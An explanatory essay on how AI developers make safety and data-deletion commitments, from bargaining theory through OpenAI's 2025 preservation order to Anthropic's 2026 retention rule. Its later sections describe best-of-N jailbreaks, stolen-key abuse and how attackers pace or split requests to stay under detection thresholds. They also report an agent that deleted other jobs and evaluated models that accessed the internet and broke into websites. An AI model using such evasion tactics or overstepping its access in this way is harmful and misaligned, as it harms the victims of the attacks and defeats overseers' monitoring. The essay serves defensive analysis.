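# Safety commitments made before new threats are known: how they bind AI developers and how they can be written to adapt

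## Why developers bind themselves, and what an unforeseen threat does to the promise

AI developers make promises about safety and privacy before they know what dangers their systems will bring. They promise to delete the data business customers send, publish rules on how anyone may use a model, and pledge to hold models back until certain safeguards are ready. A later discovery can conflict with any of these commitments. For example, a developer might promise a hospital that it will keep no record of the hospital's requests, then learn of attacks that can be detected only by comparing many stored requests. It cannot detect the attacks without breaking its promise, which would give every other customer a reason to doubt its word. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faced this kind of conflict in 2026 and adopted a rule to retain data for 30 days.

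The promise to the hospital is a precommitment, a promise or arrangement made now that limits what its maker can do later. Its credibility is the degree to which others expect the maker to keep it when doing so becomes burdensome. The opposite of a precommitment is discretion, the freedom to decide each case as it arises. An escape clause is somewhere between the two, a written condition under which the maker may suspend or loosen the commitment. Most of the theory behind these terms comes from economists and political scientists who were thinking about house sales, tariffs and inflation. It needs some adjustment for AI developers, mainly because a hospital cannot see whether a file is gone the way a trading partner can see a tariff.

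### Two reasons to give up freedom

In *Ulysses Unbound*, the political theorist Elster (2000) separates people's reasons for binding themselves from the devices they use to do it. Two reasons matter most for AI developers.

One reason developers bind themselves is that somebody else will act on the promise. The economist Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, notes that textbooks list both the right to sue and the "right" to be sued among the legal privileges of a corporation. A company that could not be sued would find it hard to borrow money or sign a contract, because the other side would have no protection if things went wrong. The right looks like a burden once a suit has begun, but the company needed it to do business in the first place. A hospital deciding whether to send patient notes to a model is in the lender's position. It would be handing over something it cannot take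 back, so it will want the developer to have something to lose.

Schelling wrote mostly about threats. He concluded that any loophole the threatener leaves himself weakens the threat as soon as the other side can see it, so he should leave as little room as possible for judgment when the moment comes. Loopholes weaken promises too. A policy of deleting everything "except where we consider retention necessary for safety" gives the hospital little that it did not already have. But promises are more burdensome than threats, because someone who makes a promise has to keep it every day, even when keeping it has become a mistake, whereas someone whose threat works never has to carry it out.

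The second reason for a binding promise is that the developer expects to be tempted to break it. Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The closing chapter of *Ulysses Unbound* describes two ways to guard against temptation: arranging never to meet it, or making oneself unable to give in. A developer takes the first route if it never writes requests to disk, and the second if it stores them under a key that only the customer holds.

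Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that even a policymaker with good aims and good information will do worse by choosing the best action at each moment than by following a rule. Their simplest example is a flood plain. Suppose society would prefer that no one build houses there, but that once houses exist, dams and levees are worth their cost. If people believed that the government would never build the levees, they would stay away. But they can work out that it will protect houses that already exist, so they build, and the army engineers then build the levees. Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that the plan that is best at the outset stops being the best choice once others have acted on it.

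The general form takes two periods. The later policy, π₂, affects what people do in the first period, x₁, because people foresee it. A policymaker who waits until the second period before choosing π₂ takes x₁ as a settled fact, and so leaves out of the calculation the term

(effect of π₂ on x₁) × (effect of x₁ on welfare, directly and through later behaviour).

Discretion does no damage only when this product is zero, meaning that either people do not react to what they expect or their reaction makes no difference. For the developer, x₁ is the hospital's decision to send its notes. By the time anyone discovers the attack, the notes have arrived, and a security team that considers only the current case will find good reasons to read them. Hospitals can foresee this, so the cautious ones do not send their notes.

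Kydland and Prescott proposed simple rules, so that anyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and institutions that make the rules slow and difficult to change "in all but emergency situations". For example, they suggested that Congress legislate monetary and fiscal policy rules that take effect only after two years. They did not say what counts as an emergency or who declares one, which are the main questions for a developer facing a new kind of attack.

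It is also unclear who is binding whom. Elster once treated constitutions as self-binding, but he changed his mind because of the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who held that people in politics only ever try to bind others. Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth than his old view, and he points out that Ulysses also put wax in his rowers' ears. A company, too, contains people with different aims. Its pledge may come from founders who want to tie their successors, or from a safety team that wants to tie the sales department. When later managers ask to loosen the pledge, outsiders will often be unable to tell whether they resemble Ulysses straining at the ropes or are people who never agreed to the pledge and know things its makers did not.

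### The event that nobody wrote down

The case for looser promises begins with the fact that no contract can list every future event that might matter to it. Economists call a contract with such gaps incomplete, and Oliver Hart and John Moore did much to work out the consequences. Where the parties have not agreed in writing what should happen, the outcome depends on who has the right to decide and on whether the parties can renegotiate. A lawyer drafting a deletion term can provide for court orders, billing disputes and known kinds of abuse, but she cannot name a method of attack that no one has yet invented.

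Kydland and Prescott dealt with uncertainty in a footnote, where they wrote that their argument still holds if each decision depends on what people can observe. They are right about events that somebody has thought of, such as a recession or a stolen password, but their solution doesn't help with an event that nobody has foreseen.

Trade negotiators have long faced this difficulty, and nearly all trade agreements contain some kind of escape clause. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, define this as any provision that lets a country suspend concessions it negotiated without violating or ending the agreement. They model two governments that have promised each other low tariffs. In each period, a shock such as a sudden price change, a new technology or a shift in public mood may raise domestic political pressure for protection. A government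 under heavy pressure may raise its tariff for that period if it pays a penalty, and then it returns to the agreement with its reputation intact. The more uncertain governments are about future pressure, the more they gain from the clause. It also makes the agreement easier to reach, because neither side has to fear locking in a division of the gains permanently.

The trade case does not carry over neatly. In the model, a government tolerates its partner's escape because it may want the same favour later. The hospital will never need to escape from the developer's promise, so it has no such motive for patience, and the developer must offer it something else, such as compensation or proof. More encouragingly for anyone who has to write a commitment, the shocks in the model can have any cause but always create pressure for protection. A clause can therefore work without specifying the cause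 of a shock if it specifies the effect.

### A numerical example

Research on central banks describes a similar design. A government hands monetary policy to a banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does, and it keeps the power to dismiss him, though dismissing him would also hurt the government. The banker can then ignore everyday political pressure but has to give way when the economy suffers an extreme shock. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how the same reasoning applies to an AI developer.

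If customers believe the promise, the developer gets extra business worth 100 a year. Each year there is a 0.2 probability that a new threat appears, and keeping the promise in such a year costs 300. In other years, the developer faces only the ordinary temptation to break the promise for a gain of 30, perhaps by using the data to improve a product.

With a rigid promise, the developer receives 100 every year and loses 300 in one year out of five, for an average of 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 40. With full discretion, it would break the promise whenever it could gain 30 by doing so. Customers know this, so nobody believes the promise and it is worth 0. With an escape clause that makes the developer lose 50 each time it uses it, the developer keeps its word in an ordinary year, because it would lose 50 to gain 30. In a year with a threat, it uses the clause and loses 50 instead of 300. The average is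 then 100 − 0.2 × 50 = 90.

| Arrangement | Year without a new threat | Year with a new threat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid promise | 100 | −200 | 40 |
| Full discretion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Escape clause, price 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Escape clause, price 50 | 100 | 50 | 90 |
| Escape clause, price 200 | 100 | −100 | 60 |
| Escape clause, price 350 | 100 | −200 | 40 |

The penalty for using the escape clause has to be larger than the developer's gain from breaking the promise in an ordinary year, and smaller than its loss from keeping the promise when an unforeseen threat appears. If the penalty were 20, the developer would use the clause every year, and customers would expect this, so the clause would in effect let the developer do as it liked. A penalty of 350 would stop it from using the clause even against the kind of threat the clause was written for. Rosendorff and Milner find the same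 two limits in trade agreements, and add that if the penalty is too high, a country that suffers a severe shock leaves the agreement altogether.

Between the limits, a lower price is better, but setting it too low does far more harm than setting it too high. Raising the price from 31 to 50 lowers the average by only 3.8, while setting it at 29 makes the promise worthless. Customers can only guess how strong the temptation is, so a developer that wants their trust should set the price well above its own estimate of that temptation.

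Now suppose the temptation in an ordinary year is 400, perhaps because customers' data has become extremely valuable or because rivals will overtake the developer if it holds a model back. A price below 400 no longer stops the developer from using the clause in ordinary years, while a price above 400 stops it from using the clause against a real threat, which would cost only 300. No price works in both situations, so the choice is again between 40 and 0. The clause can still work if an outsider can check that the threat is real. The developer then pays more than 400 if it uses the clause without the outsider's confirmation, and only the cost of the check if it uses the clause with it. If the check costs 50, the average is 90 again.

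*Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) finds this pattern in tariffs. A trade agreement can give a country flexibility in two ways. It can set a loose ceiling, so that a country that charges 10 percent may go up to 30 percent without asking anyone, or it can set a tight ceiling and allow exceptions that someone has to verify. For a given cost of verification, the loose ceiling works best when the tariff a country would choose for itself is close to the one that is best for the world, and verified exceptions work better when the two are far apart. Among 106 members of the World Trade Organization, tariffs were below the ceiling on 54 percent of product lines, though these lines carried only 22 percent of imports by value. Members had adopted safeguards, the formal exceptions, on 0.16 percent of lines. A vaguely worded AI commitment is like a loose ceiling. It may work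 well enough where the developer and its customers want nearly the same thing, but it is a poor choice where the developer stands to gain a great deal by interpreting it in its own favor.

Verification is hard when only one side knows the facts. Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, study governments that have private information about the pressure on them. In that setting, a government that uses an exception can be barred from using it again, so if it uses the exception on a small matter, it has none left for a large one. AI developers are in much the same position, because they usually know more about an attack on their models than anyone else. An outside checker would have to work as fast as the attackers, and some of the evidence may be in data the developer promised not to keep.

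The calculation leaves out several things, including the harm to people who relied on the promise. Suppose each use of the clause does 100 worth of harm to customers, on top of the 50 the developer pays. The average for everyone together falls to 100 − 0.2 × 150 = 70. With harm of 250 it falls to 40, the same as under the rigid promise, and with any more harm the rigid promise is better. If the 50 goes to the customers as compensation, it offsets part of the harm and the clause looks better. Similarly, under the rules of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the treaty system that the World Trade Organization took over, a country that uses the escape clause must negotiate compensation with the exporters it hurts or face equivalent retaliation.

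Keeping the promise may also harm strangers, which has the opposite effect. The victims of a cyberattack are often not the developer's customers. If the developer itself would lose only 40 of the 300, it will not pay 50 to get out of the promise, and it will keep a promise that everyone else would want it to suspend. People who want looser commitments tend to have these strangers in mind, while people who want tighter ones tend to think of the customers. Both kinds of harm are real, and a price based only on the developer's own gains and losses will account for neither.

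Belief in a promise can also be partial. Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003), in *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*, model a central bank that abandons its plan with a fixed probability known to the public, so that full commitment and full discretion are the two ends of a scale. Every use of an escape clause, even a justified one, may move a developer slightly towards discretion. The figure of 0.2 is the weakest part of the example, because it puts a probability on something nobody has yet described and so can only be an allowance for surprises. The figure matters because the rigid promise is worth less than no promise if the true probability is above one in three.

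### What holds a promise in place

The calculation assumes that something will charge the developer 50, or make it keep a rigid promise at a loss of 300. Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves, and that most available ways are ambiguous or unsure. AI developers have four ways to commit themselves: reputation, contract, technical design and law. These differ in who can release the developer from its commitment when an unforeseen threat arrives.

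Reputation is the easiest thing for a developer to pledge. The pledge works only if others can see both the promise and whether it was kept, and only if the developer expects to go on dealing with people who remember. Schelling saw that many promises fail the first condition because no one can observe whether they were kept. The parties then have to base the bargain on something they can observe, even if it isn't what they care about. For example, a customer who is promised deletion may have to settle for an auditor's certificate. No one person can release a developer from a public pledge, so a developer that wants to change course usually reinterprets the original wording. Schelling called this casuistry, and wrote that someone who has to give way uses it to try to keep others from treating his earlier commitment as a fraud.

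A contract sets the price of breaking it more exactly, and the other party can waive that price. In Schelling's example, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 bets a third party $5,000 that he will pay no more than $16,000, and shows the seller the bet. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel it, so the bet only changes who must agree. If the buyer had bet with a great many people, bringing them all into the negotiation might have been impractical. Similarly, a developer with three large customers can call them to ask for a waiver when a new attack appears, but if it has thousands, its promise is close to rigid even if each contract can be waived.

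Technical design can remove the choice altogether. Schelling mentions the time lock on a bank vault, and trucks with signs saying that the driver does not control the alarm or the lock. The equivalent in AI is a system that never stores requests. It resembles the last row of the table in that it allows no exceptions, whether the reason is temptation or an emergency. Engineers can rebuild the system to store future requests, but they cannot recover past ones, which may be the ones that show how an attack began.

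Law gives the decision to someone other than the party it binds. In Schelling's example, a government negotiates under a statute that its legislature will not meet in time to change, so the other side can see that the negotiators cannot give way. A law that punishes companies for breaking their published commitments does something similar for a developer. Because it applies to every company, none loses ground to a rival by keeping its word. But law is slow to change when a threat is new, and it can also force a company to break a promise, as when a court orders it to preserve what it had agreed to delete.

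Many commitments rest on more than one of these supports, and being released from one does not release the developer from the rest. The hospital may agree to waive its contract for an investigation, but the developer would still be accountable for its public statement. There would also be nothing to investigate if its engineers had built the system as the contract required.

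## Data deletion contracts and the 2025 court order against OpenAI

A hospital that uses a model usually connects to it through an API (application programming interface), which lets its own software send requests and receive answers. By default, the developer keeps a copy of both for a while so that it can look for abuse. OpenAI keeps these abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days. They can contain prompts, responses and the outputs of classifiers, the automated systems that label a request or answer as harmful or harmless. Anthropic also deletes API requests and answers within 30 days under its standard terms, which it sets out in *How long do you store my organization’s data?*

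Business customers that want faster deletion can apply for zero data retention (ZDR), under which the developer does not store prompts and answers after processing them. Both companies decide which customers get it. ZDR does not cover every feature, because some cannot work without storage. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists features outside the company's ZDR terms, including uploaded files, batches of requests and sessions in which the model runs code. Anthropic generally does not block ZDR customers from using these features, so a hospital has to check which features its programmers rely on.

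People who use ChatGPT or Claude directly have separate terms. Their conversations normally stay in their accounts until they delete them, and both companies promise to erase a deleted chat from their systems within 30 days. If a Claude user allows training on chats, Anthropic may keep them in de-identified form for up to five years, according to its consumer page, *How long do you store my data?*

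### Why customers want deletion

Many business customers have made their own promises about the data they send. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI mentioned financial records, health data, confidential business plans and proprietary research, and acknowledged that letting an AI provider keep such content would conflict with many organizations' security obligations or their commitments to the people they serve. For example, a legal research service passes its clients' questions to a model and relies on the developer's deletion terms when it tells them how it will treat their data.

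This makes it hard for customers to accept a sudden change. If the developer asks for a waiver, the legal research service might have to renegotiate with its clients before it can agree, and some of those clients owe confidentiality to others. Anthropic faced this problem after its 30-day retention rule took effect in June 2026 for its most capable models, which it calls covered models. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, it then offered eligible customers temporary ZDR for their internal applications while it introduced a system that lets customers store the monitoring data themselves.

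Health law is a weaker reason for immediate deletion than it may seem. Under HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, a hospital signs an agreement with any supplier that handles patient data on its behalf. Anthropic protects data under these agreements with encryption, access controls and audit logs, and tells customers they do not also need zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI lets customers with such an agreement send patient information to some services that retain it. A hospital may still insist on deletion because of its promises to patients or the harm a leak would do them.

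### Exceptions already in the contracts

Even under a ZDR contract, both companies may keep data when the law requires it. US law also requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so when a classifier flags an image as possible abuse material, OpenAI keeps it for staff to review, even if it came from a ZDR customer.

Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years and their classifier scores for up to seven. After two years, an investigator might therefore learn that a conversation was flagged but be unable to read it. The two-year period can also apply to customers with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements, and Anthropic keeps classifier results for them in any case. Because flagging is automated, a false alarm could leave a confidential document in storage for two years.

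OpenAI has also written an exception for risks it cannot yet name. It may withdraw ZDR from a specific customer for particular models if it gives that customer advance written notice. Under one version, called Safety Retention, it can do this when "reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk activity". OpenAI may then keep content that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read that content.

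This escape clause specifies how serious the threat must be but leaves its cause open. However, OpenAI alone decides whether the condition is met, and the published terms mention no compensation for the customer. The main cost to OpenAI of using the clause is the business it might lose. The clause also applies only from the date of the notice.

### The preservation order

The exception for legal duties became important in 2025. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other news organizations brought similar suits. The plaintiffs alleged, among other things, that people were using ChatGPT to read articles without paying, which made the chat logs potential evidence.

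OpenAI told the newspaper's lawyers in February 2024 that it was deleting data under its usual policies. The lawyers did not object until December. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence, heard the matter on January 22, 2025, and refused to order OpenAI to preserve data wholesale. But she asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted, and whether any law prevented it.

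The news organizations went back to the court in May with a letter arguing that OpenAI was deleting a significant volume of conversations. On May 13, Wang's *Order* (2025) directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise delete from then on. The order applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, and she refused in a second *Order* (Wang, 2025) on May 16. She described a hypothetical user who gets around the newspaper's paywall with ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything. If many users did this, the surviving logs would make infringement look rarer than it was. Wang recognized that OpenAI might have contractual obligations to its users but did not change her decision. At a hearing on May 27, she excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large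 organizations, from the order but kept the API in it. She also endorsed OpenAI's proposal to test, by sampling, whether the chats marked for deletion differed from the rest.

OpenAI (2025) took its objection to the district judge, Sidney Stein, on June 3. It argued that the plaintiffs had no evidence that users were deleting chats to hide infringement, and that it already held tens of billions of conversations to sample. By its reading of the plaintiffs' own position, at least 99.994 percent of the data they wanted preserved would be irrelevant to their claims. It also complained about the engineering work involved and the damage to users' trust.

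OpenAI's strongest argument was about the API. API customers could not delete individual logs, since all stored logs expired on the same 30-day schedule. The worry that users would delete logs to hide what they had done therefore did not apply to API customers.

OpenAI described its commitments to API customers as "ironclad". In a footnote, it quoted its privacy page, which promised to delete data after 30 days "unless we are legally required to retain" it. The order therefore did not force OpenAI to break that promise as written. Customers had accepted this exception, though they may have expected it to apply to an investigation of one account instead of an order covering nearly everyone.

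Stein rejected the objection on June 26. He considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete their chats because they might be infringing copyright (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data*, 2025). The affected users had little say. The court had already denied, on procedural grounds, an outsider's motion to intervene in the case.

The two sides negotiated an end to the preservation duty. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on October 9, ended it as of September 26. OpenAI could return to its normal deletion schedule for most new data, but it had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving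 logs from accounts linked to dozens of web domains the plaintiffs had named, wherever the requests came from.

In an October update to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the stored data dated from April to September 2025. The range probably starts in April because of the 30-day deletion schedule, under which chats that users deleted in the second half of April would still have been on OpenAI's systems on May 13. OpenAI kept the data apart from its other records, let only a small legal and security team open it, and had not given it to the newspapers or the court at the time of the update.

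In a separate dispute, OpenAI had to give the plaintiffs access to 20 million other ChatGPT conversations after removing or masking personal details, as it recounts in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*.

### Which promises survived

OpenAI told its zero data retention (ZDR) customers that the order did not affect them, because it had never stored their prompts and answers. This suggests that a promise never to store data can survive a court order while a promise to delete it later may not, though the treatment of OpenAI's products only partly supports this conclusion.

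| Product | Did OpenAI store conversations? | Did the order apply? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | Yes, generally until the user deleted them | Yes |
| API on standard terms | Yes, in logs for 30 days | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Yes, for a period set by the customer | No |
| API with ZDR | No | No |

Enterprise and Edu, the version for schools and universities, do not fit the lesson. OpenAI stored their conversations and promised to remove deleted ones within 30 days, much as it did for ordinary users. It could keep that promise because the order did not cover those products, but another judge might have included them. Similarly, a negotiated settlement let OpenAI resume deleting European users' chats, while the preserved chats of American users stayed in storage.

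ZDR customers did not depend on any of these decisions, which is an advantage of never storing data. But their protection was incomplete, because if a developer keeps a flagged conversation under one of its exceptions, a court can order it to preserve that conversation like any other record. Wang's order covered only data that OpenAI would otherwise have deleted, so it did not test whether a court could make a developer start recording requests it had never stored.

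The case offers less evidence about how much customers can trust OpenAI's promises, because a court ordered the change and OpenAI publicly fought it.

### What nobody can recover

Deletion protected customers from the newspapers, but it also destroyed information that the court later wanted. OpenAI kept deleting chats between Wang's refusal in January and her order in May, so the order could cover only the chats that remained.

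The argument over the missing logs continued into 2026. In July, the news organizations suing OpenAI asked the court to sanction the company (News Plaintiffs, 2026). One of their lawyers accused it of "hiding and destroying evidence" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). In 2025, OpenAI had denied deleting any data in response to the litigation. As of November 2, the court had not ruled on the main copyright question (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Sampling later chats might give some idea of what the earlier ones contained, but nobody can check the results against the missing logs.

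A security team faces the same problem when it investigates an attack that is visible only across many requests. Suppose the team discovers on June 1 a technique that attackers have used since March 1. If the developer keeps logs for 30 days, the team can examine most of May but not the first two months, when the attackers may have made their most revealing mistakes. Under ZDR, the team can examine only requests that arrive after the discovery, and only if the contract lets it start keeping them.

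The exception for flagged content does little to fill this gap. It preserves what the classifiers of the time detected as harmful. A new technique may succeed precisely because those classifiers miss it, in which case seven years of their scores might show only that they detected nothing harmful.

Keeping data also carries irreversible risks, because a developer cannot take back a leaked medical record. The 2025 order shows that a developer can also lose the right to delete what it has kept. In most circumstances, though, a developer can delete a stored request later, whereas it cannot examine a deleted one when someone discovers a new attack.

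## Anthropic's 30-day retention rule and attacks spread over many requests

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of its most capable model at the time, and announced that it would store everything customers sent to them, and every answer, for 30 days. This applied even to customers with zero data retention (ZDR), whose requests Anthropic had previously agreed to delete at once. Anthropic made the change without a court order, to find attacks that show up only when someone compares many requests.

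Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, the trained numbers that determine how a model behaves, but have different safeguards. Fable 5 is for general use, and its classifiers block requests on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology or pass them to a weaker model. Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards, and only vetted partners may use it. In its *System Card* (2026) for the two models, Anthropic judged that the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups seeking new chemical or biological weapons. It considered Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards extremely difficult to break, though not impossible. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards on almost any subject. They found none, but Anthropic acknowledged that it probably could not rule one out, according to VKTR, a technology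 news site. Storing requests would let Anthropic check later for attacks that the classifiers missed.

The rule covered all traffic to the two models, whether it came through Anthropic's services or another company's (Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*). Customers with zero-data-retention (ZDR) agreements could not avoid it by buying access from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, although on Amazon's and Google's services the stored data stays in the provider's cloud. Consumers and businesses on standard terms noticed no difference, because Anthropic already kept their data. The terms for older models did not change either. GitHub (2026), which offers several Claude models in its coding assistant, told its customers that Fable 5 was the only one that required retention.

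Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a ZDR customer can use the new models by turning on retention for one workspace, a separate area within its account, while its other workspaces keep ZDR. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it has flagged the data or the law requires keeping it. It also promised not to train new models on the data or use it for anything unrelated to safety.

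On June 12, a US government directive led Anthropic to shut down both models, as Quartz (2026) reported. Fable 5 later returned with the retention rule still in force. In September, Anthropic began offering eligible customers a temporary exemption (CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*).

### How a model becomes "covered"

Anthropic applies the rule to a category it calls covered models, so that it can add later models without writing a new policy for each. These models have abilities, for example in software engineering or cybersecurity, that are a substantial step up from earlier generations and create elevated risk if misused. Anthropic added Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to its public list of covered models on June 9, version 5.1 of each on August 31, and version 5.2 of each on November 9. No model from its Opus, Sonnet or Haiku lines is on the list.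 Once a model is listed, the same conditions apply wherever customers can access it.

Like OpenAI's Safety Retention clause, Anthropic's category does not specify the cause of the risk. But OpenAI applies its clause to one customer at a time, whereas Anthropic's category applies to everyone who uses a particular model. Anthropic can therefore keep a hospital's requests without suspecting the hospital of anything. The hospital can, however, check the list of models before it sends any requests and stay with one that is not on it.

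The definition gives Anthropic wide discretion. It contains no test score or other measurement that would let customers predict which model Anthropic will designate next, and nobody outside the company has to confirm the decision. Anthropic could also designate a model that customers already use under ZDR. It has not done so, and has so far designated each model at about the time of its release. If it did, customers who had built their systems around that model would have much stronger grounds for complaint.

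Staying with an older model also becomes less attractive over time. A legal research service that refuses retention may be content with last year's model for a while, but its competitors will be using newer ones. How much this matters depends on how many of Anthropic's future models the rule covers, and the company has said only that the rule extends to models with similar or greater capabilities.

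### Attacks that no single request reveals

Anthropic's simplest example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker takes a prompt that the model refuses and sends hundreds of slightly different versions, hoping that one will work. If each version has a 1 percent chance of getting through, the probability that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. The classifier has already judged the successful version harmless, so reviewing that request alone may reveal little. The near copies sent around it are much better evidence of an attack. If they all arrive within a few minutes, a developer could notice them even if it keeps records only briefly, but if the attacker spreads them over several weeks, the developer has to keep records for longer to see the pattern.

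In other attacks, each request is harmless on its own, and the purpose becomes clear only when the requests are seen together. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in another about remote access or what security tools can detect (Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*). The two questions together are more suspicious than either alone, but they don't prove bad intent, because a system administrator might have good reasons to ask both.

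Stolen credentials are harder to deal with, because the attacker's requests arrive under a legitimate customer's name. An API key is a secret code that a customer's software sends to identify its account, and anyone who obtains the code can use the account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from September, describes several groups that used stolen keys. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for roughly three weeks to attack other organizations. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media organizations entirely on stolen keys. He built a tool that searched public software packages for exposed keys and switched between those that worked, so that his traffic blended in with the owners' traffic.

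The thefts took place on customers' systems, not Anthropic's. A customer with a ZDR contract may therefore be the victim of an attack that the contract makes hard to detect. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026, a periodic assessment published under its scaling policy, mentions attackers who used a compromised account or key against the customer's systems, staff or clients. Anthropic had seen such attacks and caught several only by looking across many requests, according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

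### Adding up weak evidence

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the number of requests matters so much. Suppose that attackers control 1 account in 100,000, and that each request from such an account is slightly suspicious, 1.105 times as likely to come from an attacker as from an innocent user. By Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating a probability on new evidence, each request then multiplies the odds of misuse by 1.105. It is easier to work with the natural logarithm of the odds, which starts at about −11.5 and rises by 0.1 with each request:

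log odds after n requests = −11.5 + 0.1 × n.

| Requests examined together | Odds multiplied by | Probability of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.105 | 1 in 90,000 |
| 50 | 148 | 0.15 percent |
| 100 | 22,000 | 18 percent |
| 115 | 99,000 | 50 percent |
| 150 | 3.3 million | 97 percent |

The developer can learn almost nothing from one request. After 100 requests, more than four in five accounts with the same record would still be innocent, so the developer might have someone review the account but could not fairly close it. After 150 requests, misuse is very likely.

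An attacker can exploit the same arithmetic by splitting 150 requests evenly among ten accounts. Each account then has only 15, and the probability for any one account is about 1 in 22,000. The probability returns to 97 percent only if the developer can link the ten accounts. Payment details or network addresses may link them, but a careful attacker will vary these, and the best remaining clue may then be that the accounts send similar prompts.

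The 30-day limit also gives a patient attacker some protection. An attacker who sends five requests a day will have sent 150 before the first one is deleted. At three a day, the developer never has more than 90 to examine, and the probability of detection stays at about 7.5 percent. At two a day, it stays below half a percent. A longer retention period would let the developer detect slower attacks, but it would also leave more confidential data in storage.

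All these figures assume that the requests are independent pieces of evidence, meaning that once we know whether an account is innocent, one request doesn't help us predict the next. Real requests are rarely independent. The hospital may employ someone to test its defenses, and her requests will look suspicious every week for the same innocent reason. Her first few requests contain nearly all the evidence, and the rest mostly repeat it. If her 150 requests amount to only 15 independent pieces of evidence, the correct probability is 1 in 22,000, but a system that assumes independence will calculate 97 percent. A developer that acted on that figure would cut off people who protect hospitals.

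The calculation also seems to undermine the case for storing prompts. To add up the evidence, a developer needs only a running total for each account, which it can update with each request before discarding the text. Anthropic already keeps classifier results for ZDR customers, so it had most of what it needed to keep such a total before it changed the rule.

But a running total has serious weaknesses against the attacks that worry Anthropic. It cannot show whether 150 suspicious requests are independent or come from one hospital employee doing her job. It also mixes an attacker's requests with those of the key's owner. If the attacker sends 150 requests that each add 0.1, and the owner sends 300 ordinary ones that each subtract 0.05, the total ends where it started. Someone who could read the requests might quickly separate the attacker's from the owner's, for example if one set concerned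 patient records and the other a French retail chain.

The most important weakness is that the total can miss attacks nobody has foreseen. If a classifier does not recognize a new technique, it scores each request 0, so even 150 such requests add nothing to the total. A better classifier can find the attack later only if the original text still exists, which is the strongest argument for retaining prompts.

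### Finding out what happened during a gap

Anthropic's August Risk Report describes an unusually large example of such a search. From May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors test and rate Anthropic's models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even attackers with basic skills. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the classifiers and the log that would have recorded suspicious requests.

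A running total would have been useless here because there were no scores to add. But Anthropic still had the transcripts, and it used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, to check every message people had sent during the eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from exercises in which testers deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the 62 that remained unexplained, along with 30 of the deliberate tests chosen at random. They found a handful of conversations whose content could have had both peaceful and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

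The review depends heavily on Sonnet 5's judgment, because staff read fewer than a hundred transcripts and would not have seen anything the model missed. Even so, it let Anthropic give a reasonably specific answer to a question it could not otherwise have answered. By contrast, Anthropic had no monitoring record of an incident in which an employee gave an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, an open-ended task on a sensitive computer cluster. The agent started other agents, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes that it made a mistake while trying to delete its own jobs but cannot confirm this, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

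Anthropic has also used old records to find problems in its own tests. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blogger's commentary, notes that Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times during one evaluation and broke into real websites in three incidents. Nobody at the company noticed until problems at OpenAI prompted it to review past runs.

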